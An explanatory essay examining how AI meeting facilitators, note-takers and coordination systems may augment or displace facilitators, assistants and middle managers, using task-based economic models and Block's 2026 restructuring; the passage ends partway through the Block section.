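# AI, Facilitation Work and Jobs: Augmenting or Replacing the People Who Run Meetings and Coordinate Work

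## What facilitation work is, and how economists describe its automation

Facilitation means helping a group reach its aim by managing its discussion, which includes handling the agenda, giving people turns to speak, keeping time, summarizing and dealing with conflict. It is part of coordination work, which keeps people's efforts aligned and also includes scheduling, taking minutes, tracking status and passing information between teams. Employers pay people in many occupations to do some of this work, and makers of office software now sell AI systems that do parts of it. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that can follow a conversation and write replies.

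People disagree about how the systems will affect workers in those jobs. Some think the risk is small because AI is still limited. Some want AI to take over coordination, while others want developers to build it to extend what workers can do. Still others doubt that the distinction between extending and replacing workers predicts who will lose work.

### Roles in a meeting, and the jobs that contain them

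Picture a project team of eight that meets for an hour every Monday. Somebody has to find the hour in eight calendars, and somebody has to write down what the team decided. The usual roles are these:

| Role | What it involves | Who usually fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitator or chair | Sets the agenda, opens and closes topics, gives people the floor, handles conflict | A project manager or team leader, now and then a hired outsider |
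| Note-taker | Records decisions and tasks, sends round the minutes | An assistant, or a team member taking a turn |
| Timekeeper | Watches the clock and warns when a topic overruns | Nearly always the chair |
| Scheduler | Finds a time, sends invitations, moves the meeting when someone drops out | An assistant, or whoever called the meeting |
| Participant | Reports, argues, decides, takes tasks away | Everyone |

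Facilitation is the role that people sell as a separate profession. An organisation typically hires a professional facilitator from outside for a day or two, for example to run a strategy retreat where the regular boss would get in the way. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, a Microsoft Research paper, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) looked up 316 American facilitators on an online directory in February 2025. The middle half charged roughly $1,500 to $3,000 a day. The sample comes from a single directory and leaves out facilitators on a company's own staff. At those rates, hiring a facilitator one day a week for fifty weeks a year would cost a team $75,000 to $150,000, far more than a routine meeting can justify.

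In other occupations, these roles are only part of a larger job, and nobody works solely as a timekeeper. They make up a large part of the work of administrative assistants, who schedule meetings, take minutes and chase replies, but also handle travel, expenses and visitors. A project manager runs the Monday meeting but also plans the work, watches the budget and answers to the client. Agile coaches come closest to professional facilitators. They train software teams to work in short cycles, each with a fixed set of short meetings, which the coaches often run themselves. Middle managers chair meetings and carry messages between their staff and executives, but they also hire, appraise and assign work. An AI system that handles meetings well therefore affects a small part of many jobs and a large part of a few.

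### Process and content interventions

A facilitator can steer how a group talks or add to what it is talking about, and the difference affects what software can take over. Alsobay and colleagues call these process intervention and content intervention. In a process intervention, the facilitator structures the discussion without giving a view on its subject, for example by imposing an agenda, keeping time, inviting a silent member to speak, or summarising the points so far. In a content intervention, the facilitator contributes a judgement or new information, for example by recommending one of the options. The chair of the Monday meeting makes a process intervention if she remarks that two people have not yet spoken about the launch date, and a content intervention if she remarks that the date is unrealistic.

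Facilitation also differs from moderation, which in computer science usually means flagging or removing unwanted posts. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on written online discussions and found no agreed classification of what facilitators do. Some acts recur, though: explaining the rules, welcoming newcomers, summarising, balancing participation and helping people improve their points. Human facilitators tend to start with these and move on to threats and penalties only if these fail. Much of the skill lies in timing, because waiting too long risks escalation and stepping in needlessly can make a thread more hostile. Even experienced facilitators are not confident that they can tell when to step in.

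Designers of AI facilitators have to turn that judgement into instructions. In the system behind *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model reads the latest messages in a three-person chat and scores from 0 to 100 how helpful each of three interventions would be: a summary, a nudge to a quiet or straying member, and a challenge to the consensus. The score for a summary goes up when several topics run in parallel or speakers repeat themselves, and goes down if the group has just had one, for example within the last five messages. Summaries and nudges are plainly process interventions, but the challenge is harder to classify because a useful devil's advocate needs an argument, which is content.

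In 1993, Phillips and Phillips considered it obvious that computers could not perform a facilitator's key functions, which include observing the group, staying aware of its feelings and intervening. Alsobay and colleagues, who quote them, judge that software has since arguably become practical to use. Current design advice gives AI a large role in process work. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) recommends that AI lead, or act as an equal partner, in managing speaking time, restraining dominant voices, dealing with free-riders, taking notes and proposing summaries. How well AI does these tasks has to be tested in experiments.

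### What the products offer

By late 2026, buyers can find software for every role in the table. The products differ in how much of the conversation they control. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026), a guide for researchers who run group interviews, distinguishes between an AI tool that works behind the scenes, an AI that joins in as a visible co-host, and an AI host that sets the pace of turn-taking, decides when to probe and determines what counts as on topic.

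AI note-takers mostly work in the background. Google Meet's AI notes can list next steps with the tasks assigned, and can mark each decision as aligned, disagreed, shelved or in need of further discussion. In August 2026 Google began to extend note-taking to in-person meetings (Google, *take notes with me for in person meetings is now available*, 2026). Zoom's note-taker will also send summaries to a customer database or a chat channel (Gillin, *AI is everywhere in Zoom product blitz*, 2026). Another system, Ada, handles scheduling. When a user copies Ada into an email thread, it arranges the meeting and answers questions using whatever the user has shared with it (Read AI, *Digital Twin Changes the Culture of Work for 5MM Users*, 2026).

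Facilitator, an agent in Microsoft Teams, handles the tasks of a chair and timekeeper. It looks for an agenda in the invitation and posts it in the chat, or asks the group to define its goals if there is no agenda. During the meeting it shows a timer for each topic, ticks off topics once discussion of them begins, and keeps shared notes that anyone present can edit. It alerts people when the meeting overruns and helps them book a follow-up. If speakers keep mentioning someone who is absent, it tags that person in the chat. It can also create and assign tasks, which then appear in Microsoft's planning software. Microsoft lists no function for drawing out quiet members or calming a quarrel. Zoom plans a live assistant that would come closer to this by giving the user private hints about pacing and engagement, according to Gillin, but a person would still run the meeting.

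Nearly everything in Microsoft's list is process. The company plans for Facilitator to contribute to the content of meetings from February 2027, when it will begin to search the web and post an answer if someone asks a factual question and nobody replies. Microsoft (2026) expects this to happen less than once per meeting. Claude Meetings, which Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date to 12 November, already combines process and content. It joins a Google Meet call as a visible participant, takes notes, answers questions and builds documents and slides while people talk. An assistant from the company Unify speaks in its own voice on Meet and Teams calls and can host them.

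A meeting delegate is an AI system that attends a meeting and speaks in place of an absent participant. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) opens with a case close to this, in which Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, let a bot trained on his interviews and internal messages talk with his more than 1,000 employees. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) presents a "digital twin" that works on behalf of the company's own staff. A company's page about its own product is good evidence of what the product is meant to do, but no evidence of how well it does it or whether any customer has changed its staffing as a result.

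### The task model

Economists who study automation usually begin with tasks and only then ask about jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, set out a widely used version of the approach. Production, in their account, is a range of tasks, and each task goes either to labour or to capital, which includes machines and software. Imagine the tasks along a line, with those in which people have the greatest advantage at the far end. Capital does everything up to some threshold, and people do the rest. Automation moves the threshold outward. New tasks that suit people extend the far end of the line. In the simplest case of the model, labour's share of income equals the part of the line that lies beyond the threshold. The total that employers pay in wages then follows from one formula:

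**Wage bill = value added × labour share**

Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the goods and services it bought from suppliers to make it. Automation pushes the two terms on the right in opposite directions. People lose tasks, so the labour share falls, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But the firm also saves money and produces more, so value added rises, and this increases demand for labour in the tasks people still do, which is the productivity effect. New tasks raise both terms, and the resulting rise in the labour share is the reinstatement effect.

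Suppose a firm has value added of $1 million a year and a labour share of 60 per cent, so it pays $600,000 in wages. If it automates enough tasks to cut the labour share to 50 per cent, value added must rise by a fifth, to $1.2 million, to keep the wage bill the same. If value added rises by only 5 per cent, the wage bill drops to $525,000. If the firm then finds new work for people, and this raises the labour share to 55 per cent and value added to $1.1 million, the wage bill rises to $605,000, slightly more than at the start. A lower wage bill could mean fewer workers or lower pay, depending on the labour market, which the model leaves out.

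Brilliant automation threatens labour demand less than mediocre automation, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so technologies". The productivity effect is proportional to the money saved, so a system that is barely cheaper than the worker displaces the worker but creates little extra demand for labour. Their example is automated customer service. A note-taking system could fall into the same class if it replaces half an hour of a junior employee's typing but somebody then has to spend twenty minutes correcting the minutes. If an AI host competently replaces an outside facilitator who charges $2,000 a day, the saving is large, and so is the productivity effect. The facilitator may still not benefit, because the extra demand for labour arises in tasks that people still do, and other people may be the ones doing them.

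AI can also provide facilitation without taking a task from anyone. Most weekly meetings never had a paid facilitator, and Alsobay and colleagues expect cheap AI to bring facilitation to groups that could not afford it. In the model, this is a productivity effect without displacement. How much the market grows as prices fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent.

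New tasks are the hardest part of the model to predict, but office work offers a precedent. Acemoglu and Restrepo list administrative assistants among the existing occupations in which computers created new, more specialised tasks while software took over old ones. They also cite evidence that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 came in occupations where job titles or tasks changed. However, the balance between displacement and reinstatement has worsened. They estimate that between 1947 and 1987 displacement lowered US labour demand by 0.48 per cent a year, while reinstatement raised it by 0.47 per cent. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement lowered it by 0.70 per cent a year and reinstatement raised it by 0.35 per cent.

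Acemoglu and Restrepo make these estimates indirectly, from changes in each industry's labour share. They subtract what shifts in wages and the cost of capital would explain, then attribute any remaining fall to automation and any remaining rise to new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms gained the power to raise prices and profits, it would count the resulting fall in labour share as automation too. The series also stops in 2017, before any of the meeting products above existed. It shows that new tasks can fail to keep pace with automation, but not whether they will in coordination work.

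### The basic terms, applied to one meeting

A task is one unit of work, such as writing the minutes of the Monday meeting. A job is the set of tasks one person is paid to do. An administrative assistant's job might include scheduling that meeting and writing its minutes, while a project manager's might include setting the agenda and running it.

Automation means that a system does a task that a worker did before. When a team switches on a note-taker and its human assistant stops writing minutes, the firm has automated the minutes. Augmentation means that a system makes a worker better at a task, or able to do new ones, while the worker still does it. A project manager who sees a live list of open questions on the screen still chairs the meeting, but chairs it better. The same product can do both in the same meeting. Whether it automates or augments depends on whose task one is looking at,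 however the product is labelled.

Augmentation can be hard to distinguish from displacement even for one person doing one task. Autor (2026), in the MIT lecture *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Noy and Zhang gave some of 453 college-educated professionals access to ChatGPT for writing tasks typical of their occupations. Average time fell from 27 minutes to 17, and grades rose. Yet a third of those with access said they had submitted the chatbot's first output unedited, and most of the others changed little. The workers were still nominally doing the task, and doing it faster, which looks like augmentation, but the system had written nearly all of the text. Noy and Zhang thought it unclear whether the result pointed to displacement or augmentation.

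Replacement is a matter of jobs. It happens when a system takes over enough of a job's tasks that the employer no longer fills the job: the assistant retires, software handles the scheduling, the minutes and the reminders, and the firm does not advertise the post. Displacement is the loss of jobs or paid hours that results from automation, so it is the broader term. If the assistant stays but the firm cuts the contract from five days to four because the minutes now write themselves, that is displacement without replacement. (The displacement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model is something else again, a loss of tasks and of labour's share, which may or may not cost anyone a job.)

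Exposure, finally, is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If assistants like this one have ten tasks of equal weight, and AI could do or speed up six of them, their exposure is 60 per cent. This is not a forecast of job losses, though newspapers often report it as one. Autor points out that exposure is not a "sufficient statistic", meaning that it does not by itself determine what happens to the work. He contrasts ride-hailing, where technology removed the need for expertise but people still did the driving, with accounting, where it removed the supporting tasks and the expertise remained. Similarly, of two assistants with 60 per cent exposure, one might be left with four tasks that take knowledge of the firm and its people, and the other with four that almost anyone could do.

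## The view that the risk is small because AI is still limited

Many people expect employers to act slowly even where an occupation's exposure is high, because today's AI is still too limited to take over most of a job. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) calls these people "the patient". They think AI will gradually displace some workers and help others, over several decades or longer. Tawil contrasts them with "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large share of white-collar labour within about ten years, and "the excited", who expect it to create more work for people than it eliminates.

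Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, call AI a "normal technology" and expect its large effects to take decades. Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the task model, has written that neither economic theory nor the data support "exuberant forecasts" about productivity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that "most white collar jobs aren't going anywhere that soon". Tawil finds three reasons behind these views: AI systems fail at long and complex tasks, they make mistakes too unpredictably for people to rely on them, and organisations need years to rearrange their work around a new tool.

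Designers of meeting systems also play down replacement, though for different reasons. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* focuses "not on whether LLMs can replace a human facilitator" but on settings where one would cost too much or be too hard to arrange. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a virtual co-host for video meetings, built for teams without the training or money for a facilitator. Korre and colleagues advise keeping a human in charge even if AI facilitators become highly autonomous.

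The economists are writing about office work in general and the designers about particular systems, so an argument about facilitation jobs has to combine the two. In its strongest form it runs like this:

1. AI systems do only part of a facilitator's work.
2. Employers replace a person only when a system can match that person.
3. What the systems can do will not change much soon.
4. Therefore few facilitation jobs are at risk for now.

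Many in the patient camp would not go this far. Tawil notes that even in this camp, many accept that some occupations will shrink significantly within fifteen years, and gives customer service as an example.

### What the systems still do badly

AI is clearly weak at judging when to speak. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed ten experts and six open-source language models six-comment extracts from online and spoken discussions and asked whether a facilitator should step in. The experts generally preferred to leave the discussion alone, while the models chose to intervene far too often and relied more on praise and encouragement. However, the study assumes that a competent system would roughly copy the experts' restraint, and these experts were computational social scientists. Working facilitators might have intervened more. The study also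 did not include the strongest commercial models, so its result may not apply to them.

*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) tested AI delegates, which attend meetings in place of an absent person, on a research collection of recorded meetings. Delegates that worked from a prompt alone stayed silent at 51.4 per cent of the points where the absent person had a chance to speak. They had no structured record of who held which position, what the group had already covered and who had the floor. Giving the model more of the raw conversation did not solve the problem. Adding a component that updates such a record after every turn did much more to help delegates recognise when to speak. Engineers can fix this design weakness without waiting for a better language model.

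Other limits come from how people treat the software. Houtti and colleagues tested their AI co-host in a laboratory study of 68 people in 12 groups, seven of which used it. When it privately told hosts and talkative members that they were crowding others out, they explained the criticism away. The designers conclude that AI puts little social pressure on people. A human facilitator can tell the department head who hired them to let others finish, and the head will probably listen. Better phrasing might not give software the same standing. Still, this prototype followed fixed rules, and participants rated meetings with it higher than meetings without it.

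These systems are also some way from being proven products. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes an AI facilitator that researchers tested in two studies with a total of 894 people, and calls it a research prototype not validated for high-stakes settings.

So AI does only part of a facilitator's work, as the argument requires. In the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, participants rated a GPT-4o facilitator above untrained human facilitators at drawing out information and summarising it, though they also found it more distracting. AI mostly lacks judgement about timing and the authority to handle a difficult person, which are what professional facilitators are paid for. An administrative assistant's work for the same meeting is sending the invitation and taking the minutes, and software already does both. The first premise is therefore a much better reason to think the risk is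 small for facilitators than for assistants.

### Employers need not wait for an equal

The claim that employers replace people only when a system matches them is the weakest part of the argument. Employers compare costs, so a firm has a reason to switch to software that produces worse minutes than an assistant if the switch saves more than the errors cost. Tawil gives the example of a supermarket that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and keeps one employee to supervise them. The supermarket makes this change even though a checkout does not match a cashier. The example also shows that human oversight, which Korre and colleagues recommend, need not preserve many jobs.

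Software like that would be one of Acemoglu and Restrepo's "so-so technologies", which displace workers but save too little to create much new demand for labour. In the simplest case of their model, with the supply of workers and machines fixed, one can work out how large the saving from automating one more task must be before total wages rise:

**Change in total wages is proportional to ln(worker's cost ÷ machine's cost) − 1 ÷ labour share**

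ln is the natural logarithm, and both costs are for the same amount of work. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. If labour's share of income is 60 per cent, the second term is about 1.67, and the first exceeds it only when the machine costs less than a fifth as much as the worker.

Suppose an assistant's minutes cost a firm $40 a meeting, and an AI note-taker does the work for $36, including the subscription and the cost of errors. The first term is then about 0.1. The firm gains by switching, but total wages fall. Now suppose an AI host does for $50 what an outside facilitator does for $2,000. The first term is about 3.7, so total wages rise, though not necessarily the facilitator's. The formula is a rough guide at best, because it treats the economy as one sector and leaves out any new tasks. But it does show that automation alone has to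 cut costs a great deal to raise wages.

Acemoglu and Restrepo add that automation raises productivity less where wages are low and workers plentiful. They also suggest that so-so technologies may include several uses of AI in tasks that are still hard for machines. Both points matter for coordination work. An assistant's hour costs much less than a professional facilitator's, so automating it saves less. Acemoglu expects modest productivity gains from AI, which is a reason to doubt that it will soon make everyone rich. But his forecast doesn't suggest that assistants' jobs are safe, because in his model automation is bad for workers when the gains are modest.

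*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which AI systems compete with people for vacancies. A wider price gap between AI and human workers reduces displacement, because cheap AI leads firms to expand and keep people employed. As the prices converge, dismissals stop and displacement happens only through hiring, so people keep their posts but AI gets the new ones. In the model, AI adds 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when demand barely responds to price and almost nothing when it responds strongly. The parameters are stylised, so these numbers are not forecasts for any real market. The mechanism is still plausible for assistants, because a firm that would never dismiss its assistant over an AI note-taker might well leave the post empty when the assistant retires.

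Employers also misjudge what a machine can do. MIT Sloan reports Acemoglu's example of Tesla, which tried to fully automate its California assembly plant and ran into delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake. A company can reverse a decision like that, but the workers may be gone by then.

The premise has some merit where mistakes have serious consequences. Tawil points out that even if a model is right 99 per cent of the time, people may still have to check everything it produces, and checking a financial model can take nearly as long as building it. Mistakes in most meeting work are easier to catch and fix. The people who read the minutes of a weekly project meeting were in the room, and they can correct a wrong date with one email. Board minutes and records of disciplinary hearings need more careful checking, because a dispute may depend on a single sentence.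 The limits of AI therefore protect assistants who keep such records more than those who write up routine meetings.

### How fast capability is changing

People have been wrong before about what computers could do in meetings. In *Facilitated Work Groups*, Phillips and Phillips (1993) gave computers the job of handling information and communication so that the group could concentrate on judgement and the facilitator on the group. They left people four functions that they thought computers "of course" could not perform: observing, attending to relationships, staying aware of feelings and intervening.

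This view was reasonable at the time. *An Experiment Assessing Group Support System and Facilitator Effects on Meeting Outcomes* (1995) compared human facilitators with meeting software. Facilitators helped groups work together better and feel more cohesive, but the software alone did not. Neither significantly affected how well the groups performed. The software available then gave people a better way to share ideas but could not understand what they said.

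Software can now follow a discussion, keep count of who has spoken and step in with a summary or a nudge, so it can at least partly perform two of the four functions, observing and intervening. Feelings are harder, since Phillips and Phillips partly meant the facilitator's own, which they thought a facilitator needed in order to understand the group. Software may never have such feelings, but groups have responded to AI facilitators without them, so they may be less essential than Phillips and Phillips believed. Most of the change came in the last few years, after language models arrived, and anyone extrapolating from the slow decades before would have missed it. Still, the whole change took about thirty years, which could be read in the patient camp's favour.

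The best recent evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate, measured from March 2024 to October 2025 according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reckons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI may be making the researchers themselves about ten times faster. The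 effect on them must be larger than the effect on overall progress, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

Lorica notes that METR's estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. How much of this progress carries over to running meetings is also uncertain, because most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and facilitation has few of those. Tsirmpas and colleagues cite research in which experienced moderators of the same communities, working under the same rules, disagreed substantially. Developers can train a model to write correct code by running the code, but they have no such test for whether a facilitator should have interrupted someone, so progress in facilitation will probably be slower.

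But the argument holds only if capability stays roughly where it is, and even METR's lowest figure means that progress has sped up. The comparison period already included the releases of GPT-4o, which Alsobay and colleagues used, and GPT-5, which runs the facilitator in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. Published experiments also lag behind products, because recruiting groups, analysing the chats and publishing the results takes time. The limits they report are therefore partly those of models that companies have already replaced.

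People who think the risk is small can reply that benchmarks overstate what AI does at work. Tawil cites two tests from March 2026 with very different results. In the first, expert judges rated GPT 5.4's output as good as or better than a professional's on 83 per cent of tasks, which took a person seven hours on average. The second used freelance projects that take people several days, and the best system reached a human standard on only 4.17 per cent of them. Both results are now nine months old, and both concern finished work that can be graded afterwards, so neither measures how well a system handles eight people talking at once.

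AI's limited reliability is a better argument for patience than its limited capability. Narayanan and Kapoor compared OpenAI's models up to late 2025 and found that "nearly two years of rapid capability progress have produced only modest reliability gains". A human chair who lost control of one meeting in twenty would not keep the role for long, and an AI chair has to meet a similar standard.

Slow adoption is another reason given for thinking the risk is small. Factories took more than forty years to make the most of electricity, because owners had to redesign the factory floor. Meeting software can be adopted faster, since many organisations already hold their meetings in Teams, Zoom or Google Meet, and trying an AI note-taker can be as simple as changing a setting. Rewriting job descriptions and deciding who is responsible for a wrong record takes longer. A firm may therefore automate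 the minutes this year but not change its staffing until several years later.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to tell a professional facilitator who handles conflict that few jobs are at risk for now, if "for now" means a year or two. It is poor advice for someone choosing a career, and it does not hold for people whose meeting work is mainly scheduling and taking minutes.

### Meetings that never had a facilitator

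The designers make a stronger argument, which people often confuse with the one about capability. Most group discussions have no facilitator, which is why the experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* compares AI with no facilitation at all. An AI system used in these discussions therefore takes no work away from facilitators.

This argument does not depend on AI being bad at anything, so it will still hold if the models improve. It also applies to many meetings, since few routine ones could justify a professional's fee. Online, according to Tsirmpas and colleagues, volunteers or ordinary users do most of the facilitating. Automating their work might change a community, and some of them might miss doing it, but no one would lose a salary.

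The argument is flawed because designers cannot control who buys their product. A company that hires a facilitator for its annual retreat can also buy software meant for teams with no budget for one, and it could save more money by doing so.

The bigger problem with this view is that a meeting without a facilitator still involves facilitation work. Houtti and colleagues report that the burden falls on meeting leaders, who are often ill-equipped for it. Those leaders are usually managers, whose employers already pay them for the time, and an assistant may also be taking the minutes. AI used in such a meeting doesn't take a facilitator's job, but it does take over tasks that are part of the manager's or assistant's job.

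In a hypothetical firm with 100 meetings a week, two have an outside facilitator and 30 have an assistant who takes the minutes, which uses an hour and a half each time, including the meeting itself. The firm then switches on an AI facilitator and note-taker in every meeting. In 98 of them no facilitator can lose work, as the designers say. But the assistants lose 45 hours a week of minute-taking, more than one full-time post. The people who chair the meetings might save ten minutes per meeting, or about 17 hours a week. That time is spread over so many people that it would be hard to turn into a job cut, whereas the assistants' hours may belong to only two or three people.

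## The view that AI should take over coordination

Some executives want AI to replace many managers and meetings. *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, published on 31 March 2026 by Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha, argues that AI can do what a company's hierarchy does. Dorsey runs Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, which had announced more than 4,000 job cuts about five weeks earlier. Botha is a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. They complain that most companies give everyone a "copilot", which makes the existing structure work slightly better without changing it. Both men have a stake in the idea. Botha is also Block's lead independent director, as Payments Dive notes, and Sequoia invested in the company years ago.

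### From layers of managers to a model of the company

The argument begins with span of control, the number of people who report directly to one manager. Dorsey and Botha think a leader can effectively manage three to eight people. The Roman army put eight soldiers in a tent under one leader, grouped ten tents into a century, and built up from there to a legion of about 5,000. Companies grow the same way. When there are more people than one person can manage, the company adds a layer of managers, who collect information from below and pass decisions down. Each layer adds delay. Smaller teams would give each manager less to handle, but the company would need more layers, which would slow information further.

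The span also determines how many managers a company needs. Everyone except the chief executive has one boss, so a company of 10,000 needs 1,250 managers if each has eight direct reports, and 500 if each has twenty. Some companies already go well beyond eight. *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete* (Munis, 2026) reports that Meta's AI team has fifty employees for each manager, so the Roman limit seems to be more a custom than a necessity.

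Dorsey and Botha want to replace management layers with a "company world model", a picture of the business that AI continuously updates. Block's staff work mainly online, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans already exist as records that software can read. The system would use these records to work out what each team is building, what is stuck and where the company's resources are going. People would get this information from the system instead of from managers, who each now know it for one team and relay it up and down the chain.

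A second model would describe Block's customers, using payment data from Square and Cash App. Software would combine Block's basic services into offers for particular customers. In one of the essay's examples, the system detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal cash shortage and offers a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule before the owner looks for one. No product manager decided to build that offer. When the system cannot assemble an offer because Block lacks a service, the missing service goes on the list of things to build. The software would therefore help determine what people work on, as well as pass on information.

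The proposal goes further than having an AI chair the Monday project meeting, because it could remove the need for the meeting. If eight people meet mainly to report their progress, and all of them can look that up, nobody needs to schedule the meeting, run it or write its minutes.

### The people who remain

Dorsey and Botha see "no need for a permanent middle management layer" and reduce the company to three roles. Individual contributors build and operate one part of the system, and rely on the company model for the context a manager used to give them. "Directly responsible individuals" take charge of a problem that cuts across teams. One might spend 90 days working out why a certain kind of merchant is leaving Square, with authority to draw on several teams. Player-coaches replace traditional managers. They still write code or design products, but also help the people around them develop,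 and no longer spend their days in "status meetings, alignment sessions, and priority negotiations".

People also keep whatever the system cannot perceive or should not decide alone. The essay mentions intuition, cultural context, trust and "the feeling in a room", along with ethical decisions, unfamiliar situations and choices where a mistake could be fatal to the company. Professional facilitators sell much of this. Yet it is not a main duty of any of the three roles, and a player-coach who also writes code may not have much time for it.

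Much coordination work would also remain under other names. If two directly responsible individuals want the same four lending engineers for the same month, the company model can show both of them what the engineers are doing now, but somebody still has to decide whose problem matters more, and the loser has to accept the decision. Dorsey and Botha assign strategy and priority to these individuals but don't explain how to settle such a conflict. In an ordinary company, a manager above both of them would decide.

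Companies have tried to do without managers before. Zappos abolished management titles and lost many of its staff, Valve's flat structure was hard to extend beyond a few hundred people, and Spotify returned to more conventional management as it grew. Dorsey and Botha conclude that these companies lacked a technology that could route information as well as a hierarchy does. But hierarchies also settle disputes and make particular people answerable for results, and the companies may have struggled because they lost those functions. If so, better information would not have solved their problems.

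Paul Cheek, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, argues in an excerpt from his book, published in the school's *‘No One Works Here’ urges firms to replace human bottlenecks*, that the companies most likely to fall behind are those that insist on a human in the loop "for decisions that a machine could have made yesterday". For example, if software prepares a refund in one minute and the request then waits two days for a manager's approval, removing the approval would save two days, while faster software would save less than a minute.

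Cheek would leave some decisions to people, and his argument for handing decisions to machines is strongest where mistakes are easy to undo. A few emails can fix a wrongly scheduled meeting, so a person who approves each invitation mostly adds delay. Wrongly cancelling a project is harder to reverse, because the team may have dispersed before anyone notices the error. Assistants and project coordinators make many easily reversed decisions, so applying Cheek's reasoning would threaten their work more than that of the executives he is addressing.

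### Coordination as a cost

Economists have long treated coordination as a cost that limits specialisation. Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, start from the fact that people get better at a task when they concentrate on it. A larger team lets each member specialise more, but it also has more specialists to coordinate. They write this as:

**Net output per member = B(H, n) − C(n)**

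Here n is the size of the team and H is general knowledge. B is what each member produces, which rises with n because members of larger teams specialise more, and C is the coordination cost per member, which also rises with n. A team is the best size when the gain from making it slightly larger equals the extra coordination cost. Adam Smith thought the size of the market limited specialisation, but Becker and Murphy think coordination costs more often do. Most paediatricians, for instance, do not specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

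Cheaper coordination should produce larger and more specialised teams. Suppose each member's output is $12,000 times the square root of the team's size, and coordination costs each member $2,000 for every person on the team. Output per member, after coordination costs, is then highest with nine people, and the team spends $18,000 per member on coordination. If AI halves the cost to $1,000, the best size rises to 36 people, and spending per member doubles to $36,000 because the team is four times as large. A weaker gain from specialisation would produce a smaller response. Even where the amount of coordination grows, software could do all the additional work.

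This seems to conflict with Dorsey's plans, since he expects AI to make teams smaller. But Becker and Murphy's "team" includes everyone who contributes to a product, even at other firms, so a small Block could belong to a large team of suppliers. If Block does need fewer people in total, the more likely reason is that AI writes code and answers customers, which is ordinary task automation and has little to do with layers of management.

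Becker and Murphy also count more things as coordination costs than Dorsey and Botha do. Some of the costs come from poor communication, which a shared world model of the company should reduce. Others come from people who shirk because they get only a small share of what the team produces, or who take advantage of being the only ones who can do their part. The model might make shirking easier to spot, but it would not make two departments trust each other.

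Managers have another role in a model that the economist Luis Garicano published in 2000, which is to solve unusual problems. Workers deal with common problems themselves and pass the others to someone who knows more, so only a few people have to learn how to handle rare cases. If this is what managers do, a system that reports that a project is stuck can replace the person who used to pass on that news, but not the manager who knows how to get the project moving. To replace the manager, AI would also need that expertise, which is easier to imagine for a software fault than for a client who has stopped returning calls.

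In models of this kind, cheaper communication lets each manager supervise more people. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, asks what happens if some of the work cannot be made cheaper. Farach, who works at Microsoft, assumes that every worker takes up part of a manager's time, and that AI shrinks only the routine part:

**Time per worker = f + (c₀ − f) ÷ (1 + γK)**

c₀ is the time each worker takes from a manager before AI arrives, K is the amount of AI the firm has, and γ is how effectively that AI cuts routine work. The floor on the time per worker, f, represents consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can easily try out first, such as an editor's decision to run a contested story. A manager's maximum span is one divided by the time per worker.

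A manager with a 40-hour week and eight reports can give each of them five hours. If one of those hours goes to decisions that need a person and AI halves the other four, each worker takes three hours and the manager can handle thirteen people. Even if AI eliminates the routine part, the span is limited to forty. The company of 10,000 would then need 250 managers, a fifth of the original 1,250. The span can grow without limit only if workers need no time from a human manager.

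Farach assumes the floor rather than measuring it. The paper cites a benchmark in which AI models choosing between ways to proceed averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0 per cent when obtaining it would take substantial further work. That makes a floor plausible for now, though Farach is clear that it does not show how high the floor is in any firm. Dorsey and Botha in effect accept a floor when they reserve ethical and high-stakes decisions for people. But a floor does little to protect middle managers as a group if four out of five can lose their posts before the company reaches it.

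### Block since February 2026

On 26 February 2026 Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from more than 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000. Munis reports that he attributed this to AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams". He also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year, according to *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (Angelo, 2026).

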